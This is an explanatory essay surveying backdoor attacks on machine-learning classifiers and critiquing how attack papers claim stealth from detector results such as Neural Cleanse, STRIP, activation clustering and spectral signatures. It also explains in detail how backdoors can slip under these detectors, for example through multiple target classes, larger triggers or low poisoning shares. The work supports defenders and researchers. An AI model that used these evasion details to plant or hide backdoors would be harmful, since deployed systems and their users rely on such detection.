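# Measuring a backdoor attack's stealth by whether detectors miss it

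## Backdoor attacks and the claim that they are stealthy

A backdoor attack plants hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model. The model handles ordinary inputs normally, but produces the attacker's chosen output when an input contains a certain pattern or property, called the trigger. The first such attacks on neural networks date from 2017 and targeted image classifiers. Researchers have since built them for text, audio and radio signals. Those who introduce a new attack usually call it stealthy, and often support the claim with a table showing that a few well-known detectors fail to flag it. It is less clear than these tables suggest how much such failures prove.

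The standard example is the classifier of US street signs that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained in *BadNets*. It recognised ordinary stop signs correctly, but classified a stop sign with a particular sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note, as a speed limit sign. The sticker is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target class, the class the model assigns to triggered inputs. Accuracy on clean images, those without the trigger, fell by less than 1%.

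A user who lacks the computing power to train a large model either hires an outside company to train it or downloads a finished one. The user tests the model on held-out images and accepts it if its accuracy reaches some level *a\**. The attacker's model must therefore score at least *a\** on test images the attacker has never seen, and must answer every input containing the trigger differently from an honestly trained model. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* that accuracy on clean test images cannot reveal the backdoor, because it stays dormant without its trigger. Further training does not reliably remove it. When Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored classifier of US traffic signs to recognise Swedish ones, it still performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was present.

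Most attackers in the literature alter the training data. A poisoned sample is a training example that the attacker has altered, normally by adding the trigger. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker also changes the example's label to the target class, while in a clean-label attack the label stays correct. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that researchers most often poison 1% or 5% of the data. An attacker who controls the model can also create a backdoor without poisoned samples by changing the model's weights directly.

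Two figures describe how well an attack works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. If 1,000 photographs show a stop sign with the sticker and the classifier calls 950 of them speed limit signs, the rate is 95%. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs without the trigger, and the attacker wants it to match that of an honestly trained model. A drop would reveal the attack, but high clean accuracy only means that the attack has passed the easiest check.

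### Where a defender can look

A defender can examine the training data, the finished model, or the inputs the model receives in use. Each has a standard detector.

Activation clustering is the usual choice for checking training data. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, designed it for cases where someone has added crafted samples to the training set. It splits each class's training samples into two groups by the activations they produce in the trained model, and treats a distinct second group as a sign of poisoning. Spectral signatures, another method from 2018, also inspects training samples.

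*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) examines the trained model and is based on the idea that a backdoor acts as a shortcut into the target class. For each class, the method searches for the smallest change that would make the model assign inputs from every other class to it, then flags any class for which that change is abnormally small. STRIP, also from 2019, screens incoming inputs by blending each one with clean inputs. It flags those for which the model's prediction hardly varies, since a trigger tends to determine the prediction even after blending.

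Some detectors judge training samples, some judge models, and some judge single inputs. Which kind a defender can use depends on what the defender has access to. Someone who downloads a model often can't get its training data, so they can't use a detector that clusters training samples. Neural Cleanse needs the model and a set of correctly labelled samples. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) favours inspecting the model, although this often takes expertise and computing power, because the user can do it once, before deployment, and doesn't have to audit inputs afterwards.

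Detection means deciding whether a backdoor affects a model, a training sample or an input. Removal means weakening the backdoor by pruning or retraining, whether or not anyone has detected it. A user who detects a backdoor may simply reject the model instead of removing the backdoor. Fine-Pruning, a popular removal method from 2018, deletes neurons that contribute little on clean data. Wang and colleagues point out that it doesn't detect backdoors, and that users apply it on the assumption that the model is infected. Gao and colleagues call removal without a prior check "blind" and think it is usually less efficient than removal after a backdoor has been detected.

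Attack papers sometimes treat a backdoor's survival after pruning as evidence of stealth. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) reports that Fine-Pruning fails to weaken its backdoor, and explains this by saying that the backdoor's activation pattern "evades detection". But Fine-Pruning does not try to detect backdoors. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), a study of compressed models, turns this kind of pruning into a detector by flagging any model in which more than 0.1% of neurons are dormant on clean data. Even then, stealth should be judged by whether the model is flagged, because the backdoor's survival after pruning is evidence only of its durability.

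### The usual evidence

"Stealthy" has several meanings in this literature. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, distinguish triggers that the eye cannot see, poisoned samples that blend in with clean ones inside the model, backdoors that spread across the weights, and attacks that evade a particular defence. An attack can be stealthy in one sense but not another. A table of detector results is evidence about the last sense, although authors often draw a wider conclusion from it.

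The clean-image paper just mentioned is typical. Its Neural Cleanse scores are similar for attacked and clean cases and stay below the usual threshold of 2. Under STRIP, the entropy of the predictions (a measure of how much they vary) has a similar distribution with and without the trigger, so the paper concludes that the attack is "resilient to STRIP defense". In *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2024) make the much stronger claim that their triggers are "undetectable by both human eyes and testing tools". They reached this conclusion after running STRIP on 20 images before and after adding the trigger, doing the same with SCALE-UP (another method for screening inputs), comparing heatmaps of the image regions that drove the model's predictions, and finding no Neural Cleanse score above 2.

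Papers on defences rarely check claims that backdoor attacks are stealthy. Only 9 of the 183 that Abad and colleagues surveyed report any result on the stealth of the attacks they defend against.

### A specimen from radio

*On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) presents an attack on classifiers that identify which of eleven modulation schemes a radio signal uses. A modulation scheme is the way the sender encodes data onto the wave. The attacker alters signals before transmission and uses explainable AI, a family of methods for rating how much each part of an input matters to a prediction, to help decide where to place the trigger. The paper compares this attack with two earlier ones, Ref1 from 2023 and Ref2 from 2024, both of which assume access to the model.

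The new attack does best where noise is heavy. At a signal-to-noise ratio of −16 dB its success rate is 68.7%, against 22.7% for Ref1 and 41.4% for Ref2. At 16 dB, where the signal is clear, the three stand at 80.3%, 73.6% and 80.5%. As evidence of stealth the authors first show that clean accuracy survives the attack, and then give these detector results:

| Attack | Neural Cleanse (flags above 2) | STRIP: entropy gap between clean and triggered | STRIP: detection confidence | Activation clustering: detection |
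|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ref1 | 1.1 | about 0.05 | 60% | 29.3% |
| Ref2 | 2.6 | about 0.8 | 95% | 72.2% |
| New attack | 0.92 to 1.13 | about 0.02 | 54% | 8.15% |

Salmi and Bogucka read the table as showing that their attack and Ref1 are "more stealthy" than Ref2. That is a fair reading for these three detectors, since Ref2 does worst in every column. The new attack's lead over Ref1 is much smaller. Ref1's Neural Cleanse score lies within the new attack's range, and the STRIP figures are close. Only activation clustering shows a large difference between the two, and Salmi and Bogucka do not define the percentages they report for it.

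They also do not state which data the detectors ran on, which of their three classifiers the detectors examined, or the signal-to-noise ratio. The ratio matters particularly for Ref1, whose backdoor works on fewer than a quarter of triggered signals in heavy noise. A detector may miss such a weak backdoor because there is little to detect.

A companion paper is more explicit about data. Salmi and Bogucka (2025), in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, put a different attack, one that exploits distortions in the transmitter's power amplifier, through the same three detectors. All three tests there used the trained, backdoored model together with clean and triggered test signals:

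- Neural Cleanse gave all eleven classes scores between 0.92 and 1.13.
- STRIP found a mean entropy of 1.83 for clean signals and 1.81 for triggered ones.
- Activation clustering produced a silhouette score, which measures how cleanly clusters separate, of about 0.07, where the authors expect more than 0.4 for a detection.

STRIP screens incoming inputs, so test signals are the right material for evaluating it. Activation clustering is meant to find poisoned samples among the training samples of a class, but the companion paper measured whether it separates triggered test signals from clean ones. The paper also does not mention clustering each class separately. If all eleven schemes were pooled, the two clusters could easily reflect differences between schemes rather than the presence of the trigger. If the specimen's 8.15% comes from the same procedure, it is poor evidence of what a defender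 with the training set would have found.

The papers also study different attacks on differently configured signals, yet oddly they report the same Neural Cleanse range to two decimal places, the same entropy gap of 0.02 and the same figure of 54% for STRIP (an upper bound in the companion paper). Neither paper comments on the match. A shared set-up may be an innocent explanation, but until someone explains the match, the row for the new attack deserves less weight than the rows beside it.

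### The argument behind the table

To get from a table like this one to the word "stealthy", a reader has to grant four things:

1. The authors ran each test in such a way that a miss means something.
2. The detectors they chose stand for those that defenders would use.
3. The miss carries over to detectors that played no part in designing the attack.
4. The miss survives a defender who knows how the attack works and responds to it.

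Therefore the attack is stealthy.

The specimen gives some support for the first premise, because its detectors caught Ref2 and so were evidently working to some degree. Many papers do not show even that. But the table has no row for a clean model, so nobody can tell how often the same settings would raise a false alarm, and the doubt about the data remains.

The three detectors date from 2018 and 2019 and the attack from 2026, so they are not a fair sample of what a defender could run today. Using old detectors does make results from different papers roughly comparable. Defence research also relies on older methods. Abad and colleagues found that STRIP and Fine-Pruning were the second and third most common baselines for new defences, and that the newest of the most frequently used baselines dates from 2021.

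The third premise looks weakest where researchers explain why a detector missed their attack. Salmi and Bogucka say the amplifier attack gets low Neural Cleanse scores because the method looks for a pattern added to the input, and amplifier distortion is not an added pattern. The clean-image paper similarly says that Neural Cleanse focuses on fixed patches, while the paper's trigger varies from image to image. Both explanations are plausible, and both attribute the miss to an assumption built into Neural Cleanse. A detector without that assumption might catch the attack.

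The specimen has no evidence about the fourth, since nobody in it adjusts a detector after learning of the attack. Tajalli and colleagues give a general reason for caution: defences are incomplete and change over time, so an attack that evades one may still leave a measurable trace that another can detect.

How many of the premises an author needs depends on the claim. "These three detectors, at these thresholds, missed the attack" requires only the first. "More stealthy than Ref2" also requires the second and third if it means more than a lower score on three particular tests, because a different detector could reverse the order. Ma and colleagues' "undetectable", taken literally, would not follow even from all four, since it also covers tests that nobody has yet devised.

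## The Neural Cleanse anomaly index

The attack papers described so far compare their Neural Cleanse score with 2 and count anything lower as a miss. Wang and colleagues call this score the anomaly index. It compares the classes of one model with each other, so a defender can calculate it without a clean model for reference. But this also makes the score depend on the other classes as much as on the target class.

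### From a mask to a score

The trigger that Neural Cleanse searches for in each class has two parts. The pattern, Δ, is an image that holds the trigger's colours. The mask, *m*, is a grid with one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern overwrites the original image *x*:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

A pixel with a mask value of 0 keeps its colour, and a pixel with a value of 1 takes the pattern's colour. Starting from clean images, an optimiser adjusts *m* and Δ to minimise

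classification loss + λ · |m|

The first term is small when the model assigns the altered images to the class under test. The second penalises large triggers because it contains the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of the mask's values. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight λ during the search so that the trigger still makes the model assign more than 99% of clean images to the class. They tested this on digit and traffic-sign models whose real trigger was a 4×4 white square, with a norm of 16. The search found triggers in the same place as the square, with norms of 12.0 and 14.7.

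The search does not have to recover the attacker's own trigger, because a high score only requires that some unusually small mask works. In two face-recognition models, the real triggers had norms of 3,481 and 3,598, while the triggers the search found had norms of 311 and 574. The found triggers looked different and were elsewhere in the image, but they still activated the backdoor.

Running the search for every class gives a list of norms, one per class. The defender takes the median of the list and then each norm's distance from that median. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect. Then

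anomaly index = |norm − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the scaled MAD match the standard deviation when the norms are normally distributed, so the index is roughly a number of standard deviations. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index exceeds 2 and its norm is below the median.

Suppose a model has nine clean classes with norms of 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 107, 110, 112 and 115, and a target class with a norm of 30. The median is 103.5 and the MAD is 6, which becomes 8.9 after scaling. The target class is 73.5 below the median, so it scores 8.3, far above the threshold. If its norm were 85 and the others stayed the same, it would score 2.1 and the defender would still flag it. At 88 it would score 1.7 and pass, so an increase of three units, about 3% of a typical norm, is enough to avoid detection.

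### Versions of the index

The formula uses the absolute distance from the median, so a class with an unusually *large* norm also gets a high index. If the example class with a norm of 115 had a norm of 130 instead, its index would be 3.0. Wang and colleagues ignore such classes because a large mask means the class is hard to reach. An implementation that took the highest index would flag a harmless class.

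Published versions of the index differ on whether large norms count and on other details. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* calculates the index from the smallest norm alone. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Ni and colleagues (2022) report the maximum index over all classes and do not state whether large norms count. In *Dormant Neural Trojans*, Fu, Kiourti and Li (2022) keep the sign, so a small norm gives a negative index, and they flag a model if its index is below −2. They also omit the constant 1.4826.

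That omission makes every score about 48% larger in magnitude while the threshold stays the same. The target class at 88 in the example would score −2.6 and fail. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, a traffic-sign model with an ordinary patch backdoor scores −2.2, which counts as a detection. With the constant, it would score about −1.5 and count as a miss.

*Poison-then-Hide* (2026), an attack paper, uses the index with several changes. It measures each mask by its average value instead of its sum, which doesn't affect the index because every norm is divided by the same number. It also adds a penalty that favours smooth masks, fixes the weights of all the terms, and stops after 300 iterations or once the model's mean confidence in the class reaches 0.99. These changes could affect the result more. A search that stops as soon as the trigger works may end before the target class's mask has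 shrunk enough to stand out.

### What the threshold means

In a normal distribution, about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean, which is why Wang and colleagues say that a data point with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. More precisely, a clean class has about a 5% chance of landing that far from the middle, or 2.3% if only small norms count. Neither figure is the probability that a class with such a score is a backdoor's target.

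The two are easy to confuse, and Wang and colleagues do so in the original paper. Their six backdoored models all scored above 3, which they interpret as a "> 99.7% probability of being an infected model". *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) similarly takes an index above 2 to mean that the model "has a backdoor with 95% confidence", and any lower index to mean that the model is clean. *Towards A Critical Evaluation* makes the same mistake about scores above 2.

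Each class in a model also adds another opportunity for a false alarm. If the norms of a clean model's classes are independent draws from a normal distribution whose median and spread the defender knows exactly, each class has a 2.3% chance of crossing the threshold on the low side. With ten classes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.977¹⁰, or about 21%. With the 43 classes of GTSRB, a widely used set of German traffic signs, it is 63%.

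The chance that a flagged model is backdoored also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose that 1% of the ten-class models on a download site are backdoored, and that the detector flags 90% of these and 21% of the clean models. Out of 10,000 models, it would flag 90 backdoored ones and about 2,080 clean ones, so a flagged model would have a 4% chance of being backdoored.

### False alarms in practice

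The 21% figure is idealised, and measured rates fall both above and below it. Fu and colleagues trained 50 clean models on MNIST, a ten-class set of handwritten digits. None scored below −2, and 44% scored below −1. Since their index lacks the constant, these cut-offs correspond to about 1.35 and 0.67 on the usual scale. At those cut-offs, the idealised calculation gives false alarms for 60% and 94% of clean models. The real norms must have had a shorter lower tail than a normal distribution. Wang and colleagues note that the norms are asymmetric, since they can't fall below zero.

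If clean models of a certain kind never score above 1.35, a defender could lower the threshold to 1.35 with few false positives and catch an attack that scores 1.7. Fifty clean models are too few to show that the false positive rate at that threshold is zero (it could be as high as about 6%), but they are more than attack papers usually provide.

Other clean models do exceed the threshold. *Towards A Critical Evaluation* compared clean and backdoored versions of four large networks on two datasets, GTSRB and CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of ten kinds of object. The trigger was a small patch covering 3.5% of the image, the sort that Neural Cleanse should find, and it worked more than 99% of the time. The index classified both versions correctly in only one of the eight pairs. In two pairs, both on GTSRB, it flagged both the clean and the backdoored model, and in the other five it flagged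 neither. It therefore detected three of the eight backdoored models and raised false alarms on two of the eight clean ones. These figures are rough because each pair had only one model of each kind, but results from a detector that performs like this are weak evidence about stealth, whether or not it flags a model.

The original experiments are harder to interpret. Every clean model scored below 2. One was a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, for which such a low score would be practically impossible under the idealised model. In the backdoored version of that model, however, the index flagged 23 clean classes along with the real target, close to the 29 false flags that the normal distribution predicts. Wang and colleagues do not explain why the two versions differ so much. They regard the false flags as useful warnings, because those classes are easier to reach than the rest.

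A small mask shows that a class is easy to reach, but it does not prove that someone planted a backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (2023) notes that minimising the same loss as Neural Cleanse also produces universal adversarial perturbations, which are single changes that make an ordinary model misclassify many different inputs. It links these perturbations to another failure, in which the search gets stuck at a poor solution and misses even a patch trigger. It prefers to score a model by differences in the reconstructed triggers' success rates, which it considers easier to interpret than differences in norm. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) keeps the index but drops the fixed threshold, which it found could produce very high false-positive rates, and instead reports AUC, which covers all thresholds.

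### Too few classes, too many, and several targets

The index is useless when a model has only two classes. The median lies halfway between the two norms, so both are equally far from it, and that distance is also the MAD. The index is therefore always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. *Towards A Critical Evaluation* gives this proof and concludes that Neural Cleanse will classify every two-class model as clean, whether or not it has a backdoor.

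The index is hardly more reliable with three classes. The middle class lies at the median, and the MAD equals the smaller of the two gaps on either side. A target norm of 30 alongside clean norms of 100 and 101 gives an index of 47. If the target norm stays at 30 but the clean norms are 100 and 160, the index is 0.79. The verdict changes only because of how close the two clean norms are to each other.

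When a model has many classes, the difficulty is partly computing time. The model with 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours to examine, at 14.6 seconds per class. Wang and colleagues reduced this to 1.3 hours by stopping each search early, completing it only for the 100 most suspicious classes, and estimating the spread from another 100 chosen at random. The index hardly changed (3.92 against 3.91), but the number of false flags fell from 23 to 9, so that number depends on how thoroughly someone runs the search.

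Several target classes in one model create another problem, because the index looks for a minority that differs from the rest. The example above shows how this works. Start with the target class and nine clean ones, then turn the clean classes with the smallest norms into targets one at a time:

| Target classes out of ten | Index if each target's norm is 30 | Index if each target's norm is 80 |
|---|---|---|
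| 1 | 8.3 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Adding target classes increases the MAD, which lowers the anomaly index of every target. If the targets' trigger norms are very small, the index stays above the detection threshold until half the classes are targets, when it drops to its two-class value. Fewer targets are enough to avoid detection when their norms are closer to those of the other classes.

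Wang and colleagues found the same weakness by experiment. In the traffic-sign model, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets. They could detect up to 3 targets out of 10 on MNIST, and up to 24 out of 65 and 375 out of 1,283 in two face-recognition models. The trigger search still worked in the traffic-sign model. Every target class had a smaller norm than every clean class, and the reconstructed triggers looked like the real ones. Only the final step, the anomaly index, failed, so a defender who looked at the norms or the triggers could have noticed the targets it missed.

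In an attack paper, Xue and colleagues describe one attack that uses three triggers, each with its own target class. On ten classes taken from TinyImageNet, Neural Cleanse flagged classes 0, 2 and 7, while the true targets were 0, 1 and 2. Xue and colleagues still call the attack robust to Neural Cleanse, because the reconstructed triggers did not resemble the real ones and the attacker could still use class 1, the target Neural Cleanse missed. This is a reasonable argument that the backdoor is hard to remove, but it does not show that the attack evades detection, since a user who rejects any flagged model would never have deployed this one.

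### Triggers that are not small patches

Neural Cleanse expects the target class to need a much smaller mask than the others, so a large trigger should weaken it. Wang and colleagues enlarged a white square on traffic signs from 4×4 pixels to 16×16, a quarter of the image. Beyond 14×14, the norm of the target's mask was similar to those of the other classes, and the index fell below 2. The limit was 18% of the image on MNIST, while on the face model with 1,283 classes they detected triggers covering up to 39%. They attribute the difference to the mask norms of the clean classes. Where these are large, even a large trigger can have a small norm by comparison. The trigger's complexity mattered less, since a square of randomly coloured pixels was still detected on all four datasets they tried.

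Some triggers have no patch. Peng, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack*, tested a checkerboard in a corner of the image, a faint wave across the whole image, and a slight warping of the image. They compared ordinary backdoors, which make the model almost certain of the target class, with under-confident ones, which make it consider the target class only a little more likely than the other classes. The table gives the backdoors' anomaly indices, with a dagger where the target class did not have the smallest norm in the model.

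| Trigger and type of backdoor | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, ordinary | 2.20 | 5.75 | 5.94 | 4.77 |
| Patch, under-confident | 1.73† | 3.93 | 3.83 | 2.16 |
| Wave, ordinary | 1.87 | 1.63† | 2.67 | 3.83 |
| Wave, under-confident | 1.19 | 1.12† | 1.97 | 1.07† |
| Warp, ordinary | 1.57 | 0.84† | 2.98 | 1.15† |
| Warp, under-confident | 1.26† | 1.81† | 1.49† | 1.31† |

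Among the ordinary backdoors, the index catches the patch on all four datasets, the wave on two and the warp on one. Neural Cleanse is therefore weaker against triggers that are not patches, but it still catches some of them. The warp scores 2.98 on traffic signs, even though no mask and pattern could reproduce a warp exactly. The search only needs to find a small change that has the same effect, and in that model it evidently did. A trigger won't necessarily escape detection because it is not a patch, and one that escapes on one dataset may be caught on another.

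Neural Cleanse's standard search may miss backdoors that respond only to inputs from certain classes. It looks for one trigger that works on inputs from every class other than the target, and a small trigger of that kind may not exist. Wang and colleagues instead searched each pair of source and target classes separately, which succeeded in a single test on MNIST. Checking every pair multiplies the computation by the number of classes.

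### Whether 0.9 is stealthier than 1.7

A lower index does not mean a stealthier backdoor, although authors often go beyond the verdict and interpret it that way. Xue and colleagues report a maximum index of 0.81 for a CIFAR-10 model with one of their backdoors, 1.65 for a model with another, and 1.32 for a clean model. If a lower index meant greater stealth, the first backdoor would be better hidden than no backdoor at all, which makes no sense.

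More plausibly, the search found no shortcut in the first model, and the two lower figures reflect ordinary variation among the norms of clean classes. Fu and colleagues' clean models, one for each of four datasets, scored between −0.6 and −2.2, or between 0.4 and 1.5 on the usual scale, a range that includes both 0.81 and 1.32. Because those models used different datasets and networks, the range is only a rough guide to how much the index would vary if Xue and colleagues retrained their clean model several times. Their paper gives one figure per model, so it doesn't show that variation.

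Fu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show the same reversal, with −2.2 for the clean model and −0.7 for the attacked one. Their backdoor stays inactive until the attacker changes some of the model's weights, so the model did not yet respond to the trigger when it was inspected, and its low score was correct.

Peng and colleagues are more careful than most about when they use the index to rank attacks. They treat a smaller value as better for the attacker, but they don't compare two attacks when both values are marked, here with a dagger. The mark means that the target class does not have the smallest norm, so the reported index belongs to some other class. This is true of both values in three of their twelve pairs, including the warping attack on CIFAR-10, where the index rises from 0.84 for the ordinary backdoor to 1.81 for the under-confident one. A reader who took those numbers at face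 value would conclude that the new method had made the backdoor much easier to find, but both numbers describe clean classes.

The same reasoning applies when only one of the two values has the mark, although Peng and colleagues don't extend it that far. For the wave on CelebA, the index falls from 3.83 to 1.07†. Only the first value measures how far the backdoor's target class stood out. Together, the values show that the target class no longer has the smallest norm, which is better evidence of concealment than the size of the drop.

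When the target class has the smallest norm, the index is computed for the right class, but an attack can still score only just under the threshold of 2. For the under-confident wave on GTSRB, Neural Cleanse ranked the true target first among 43 classes but gave an index of 1.97, missing the attack by 0.03. The under-confident patch has a lower index than the ordinary patch on every dataset, but a defender using the standard threshold would still catch it on three of the four. Peng and colleagues say the index falls because the model is less sure of the target class, which keeps the classification loss high during the search and leads the optimiser to enlarge the mask to reduce it.

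Two scores below the threshold of 2 may also differ for reasons unrelated to the target. The index is a ratio, and a wider spread among the clean classes lowers it just as a larger target norm does. In the worked example, a target at 88 was 15.5 below the median and scored 1.7. If the MAD were 12 instead of 6, the same gap would give 0.87, although the backdoor would be just as easy to reach. A defender who only checks whether a score exceeds 2 would treat 0.9 and 1.7 the same way. But if the defender knows that clean models of this type seldom score above 1.3, only the model scoring 1.7 is suspicious, so in that setting the model scoring 0.9 is harder to detect. Determining which situation applies requires a number of clean models with the same architecture and dataset.

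*Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024) includes clean models but makes little use of them. The clean and backdoored models have almost the same index on GTSRB and MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored model scores higher than the clean one but stays below the threshold of 2. The paper concludes from these results that its method is "impervious to neural cleansing". The GTSRB and MNIST results support a claim of evasion, but the CIFAR-10 difference is in the direction that Neural Cleanse predicts. A better-chosen threshold might have detected that backdoor, depending on how much the index varies among clean CIFAR-10 models.

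The formula can also be used to check some published scores. At least half the classes in any model must have an index of 0.67 or less, because half the distances from the median are no larger than the MAD. With an odd number of classes, one class lies exactly at the median and scores zero. Salmi and Bogucka's paper on amplifier distortion reports scores between 0.92 and 1.13 for all eleven of its classes, which are modulation schemes. Eleven classes cannot all score that high on the index Wang and colleagues defined, so the figures must come from a different calculation, for which the threshold of 2 has no established meaning.

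## Scores for training samples and incoming inputs

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and STRIP score training samples or incoming inputs instead of whole classes. Someone has to choose a cut-off or a number of samples to discard before any of the three can flag anything. Whether an attack paper reports a miss often depends on that choice.

### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) treats a poisoned class as a mixture of many clean samples and a few samples from other classes that carry the trigger and a false label. The trigger is a strong clue to the label, so training should amplify it inside the network. The two groups should then lie further apart in the model's representations (the vectors of internal activations it computes for each input) than in the raw images.

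The defender trains a network on the suspect data and takes each class in turn:

1. Compute the representation *h* of every sample in the class and subtract the class mean.
2. Find the top singular vector *v*, which is the direction in which the centred representations vary most.
3. Score each sample by ((h − mean) · v)², its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
4. Remove the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones.

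Then the defender retrains the network on what remains.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, after adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. In 27 of 36 runs with their main type of network, the method removed every poisoned image or all but one. The worst run left 57 of 250, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a network trained on clean data. Four runs left ten or more poisoned images, and in all four the attack had succeeded less than 90% of the time before removal, which suggests that a partly learned backdoor leaves a weaker trace.

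### Why a large shift can go unnoticed

The method finds poisoned samples only if they dominate the direction of greatest variance. If a share ε of a class is poisoned and lies at distance *d* from the clean samples, the poison increases the variance along the line between the two groups by ε(1 − ε)d². Tran and colleagues derive this term in their appendix.

Suppose the distance is 10. The added variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9 if 10% of the class is poisoned, and 0.01 × 0.99 × 100 = 0.99 if 1% is. Suppose that without the poison, the representations have a variance of 1 in the direction of the shift and 4 in another direction, such as the one separating small birds from large ones.

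| Share poisoned | Variance along the shift | Variance in the other direction | Top direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 + 9 = 10 | 4 | the shift |
| 1% | 1 + 0.99 = 1.99 | 4 | the other one |

When 10% of the class's samples are poisoned, they get an average score of 82 and the clean ones 2, so the method finds nearly all the poison. At 1%, *v* doesn't separate the two groups, and both average 4. In a class of 5,000 samples, 50 of them poisoned, the method removes 75 samples and on average catches fewer than one of the 50. The poisoned samples are still ten standard deviations from the clean ones, and a defender who also scored samples along the second direction would find them easily. The method goes from missing the poison to finding it at a poisoned share of about 3.1%.

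Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if d² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on either population's variance in any direction. The distance this requires grows as the poisoned share shrinks. In the example σ² is 4, so the required distance is 15.5 when 10% of the samples are poisoned and 49 when 1% are. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the method already succeeds at 10% with a distance of 10.

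Detection depends on the poison's share of the target class, but papers usually report its share of the whole training set. If an attacker poisons 1% of a dataset with ten equal classes and puts all the poison in one class, it makes up about 9% of that class. With a hundred classes, it makes up about half. The same "1% poisoning rate" can therefore be easy or hard to detect.

More variety among the clean samples should also hurt the method, since it raises the variance that the poison has to exceed. Tran and colleagues tested this by merging cats and dogs into one "pets" class and adding poisoned cars to it. The method still removed every poisoned image in all eight runs, so that much extra variety was evidently not enough to hide the poison.

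### The number the defender has to guess

The defender has to set an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from every class. If the defender of a ten-class dataset assumes 500, the method removes 750 samples from each class, or 7,500 in total, and at least 7,000 of them are clean. It would remove just as many from a dataset with no poisoned samples. If the defender assumes 100 when there are 500, the method removes 150 samples from the target class and leaves at least 350 poisoned ones.

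*Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the spectral signatures method does not detect whether an attack has taken place or which class it targets. A claim that the method "failed to detect" an attack is therefore meaningful only if it includes the share of poisoned samples the method removed and the share of clean samples it removed.

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) report both the detection rate and the false-positive rate in *A Benchmark Study of Backdoor Poisoning for DNN Classifiers*. Their attacks added 1,000 images to one CIFAR-10 class, with a trigger that changed a single pixel. Because a defender is unlikely to know how many samples are poisoned, they set one cut-off for all classes at the point where the method discarded half of the clean images. The method found between 44% and 67% of the poisoned images across six trigger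 strengths. At three of those strengths, it did worse than discarding half of all images at random, which would find 50%. The comparison is rough, since the method may have discarded more or less than half of the clean images in the target class itself. Even so, the method did miss the attack, and readers can tell how badly only because the paper also reports the false-positive rate.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested a detector against a clean-label attack with 100 poisoned images in the target class. The detector was given the target class and flagged the top 15% of scores, or 135 images. For most of the pairs of classes tested, none of the 135 was poisoned. The paper attributes this to a lack of separation between poisoned and clean images. But if the two groups had the same distribution of scores, about 15 of the poisoned images would land in the top 15% by chance, and the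 probability of finding none would be less than one in a million. The poisoned images must have been unusually close to the class mean along *v*. The attack therefore evades a detector that removes high scores, but the scores of poisoned and clean images still seem to differ.

Other settings matter as much as the assumed number. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, studied models that summarise program code. They call it impractical to assume a known poisoning rate, and removed a fixed 10% or 15% of the data instead. They also varied the model that supplies the representations and the number of top directions used for scoring, from 1 to 50. In two-thirds of the attack scenarios, the settings that earlier papers had copied from one another were not the best. In one scenario, with 5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 100%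 of the time after a defence with the usual settings, but 4.29% of the time after a defence with the best ones.

An attack paper using the usual settings would have reported complete evasion. But the 4.29% is a best case, because Le and colleagues chose the settings by retraining the model and measuring the attack, which a defender who does not know the trigger cannot do. They found no single setting that was best everywhere.

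Even recall, the share of poisoned samples removed, turned out to be a poor guide to whether a detector protects the model. Le and colleagues found that it correlates only weakly with the attack success rate after retraining. All their attacks worked 100% of the time with just 1% of the data poisoned, so a defender who removes nine-tenths of the poisoned samples from a dataset that is 10% poisoned may still have a fully working backdoor. In Tran and colleagues' worst run, by contrast, the backdoor stopped working although nearly a quarter of the poisoned samples remained.

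### Activation clustering and its three rules

Activation clustering also works through the training set one class at a time. Chen and colleagues reduce the activations of the last hidden layer to ten dimensions with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions in the data. They then split the samples into two clusters with *k*-means, which assigns each point to the cluster with the nearest center.

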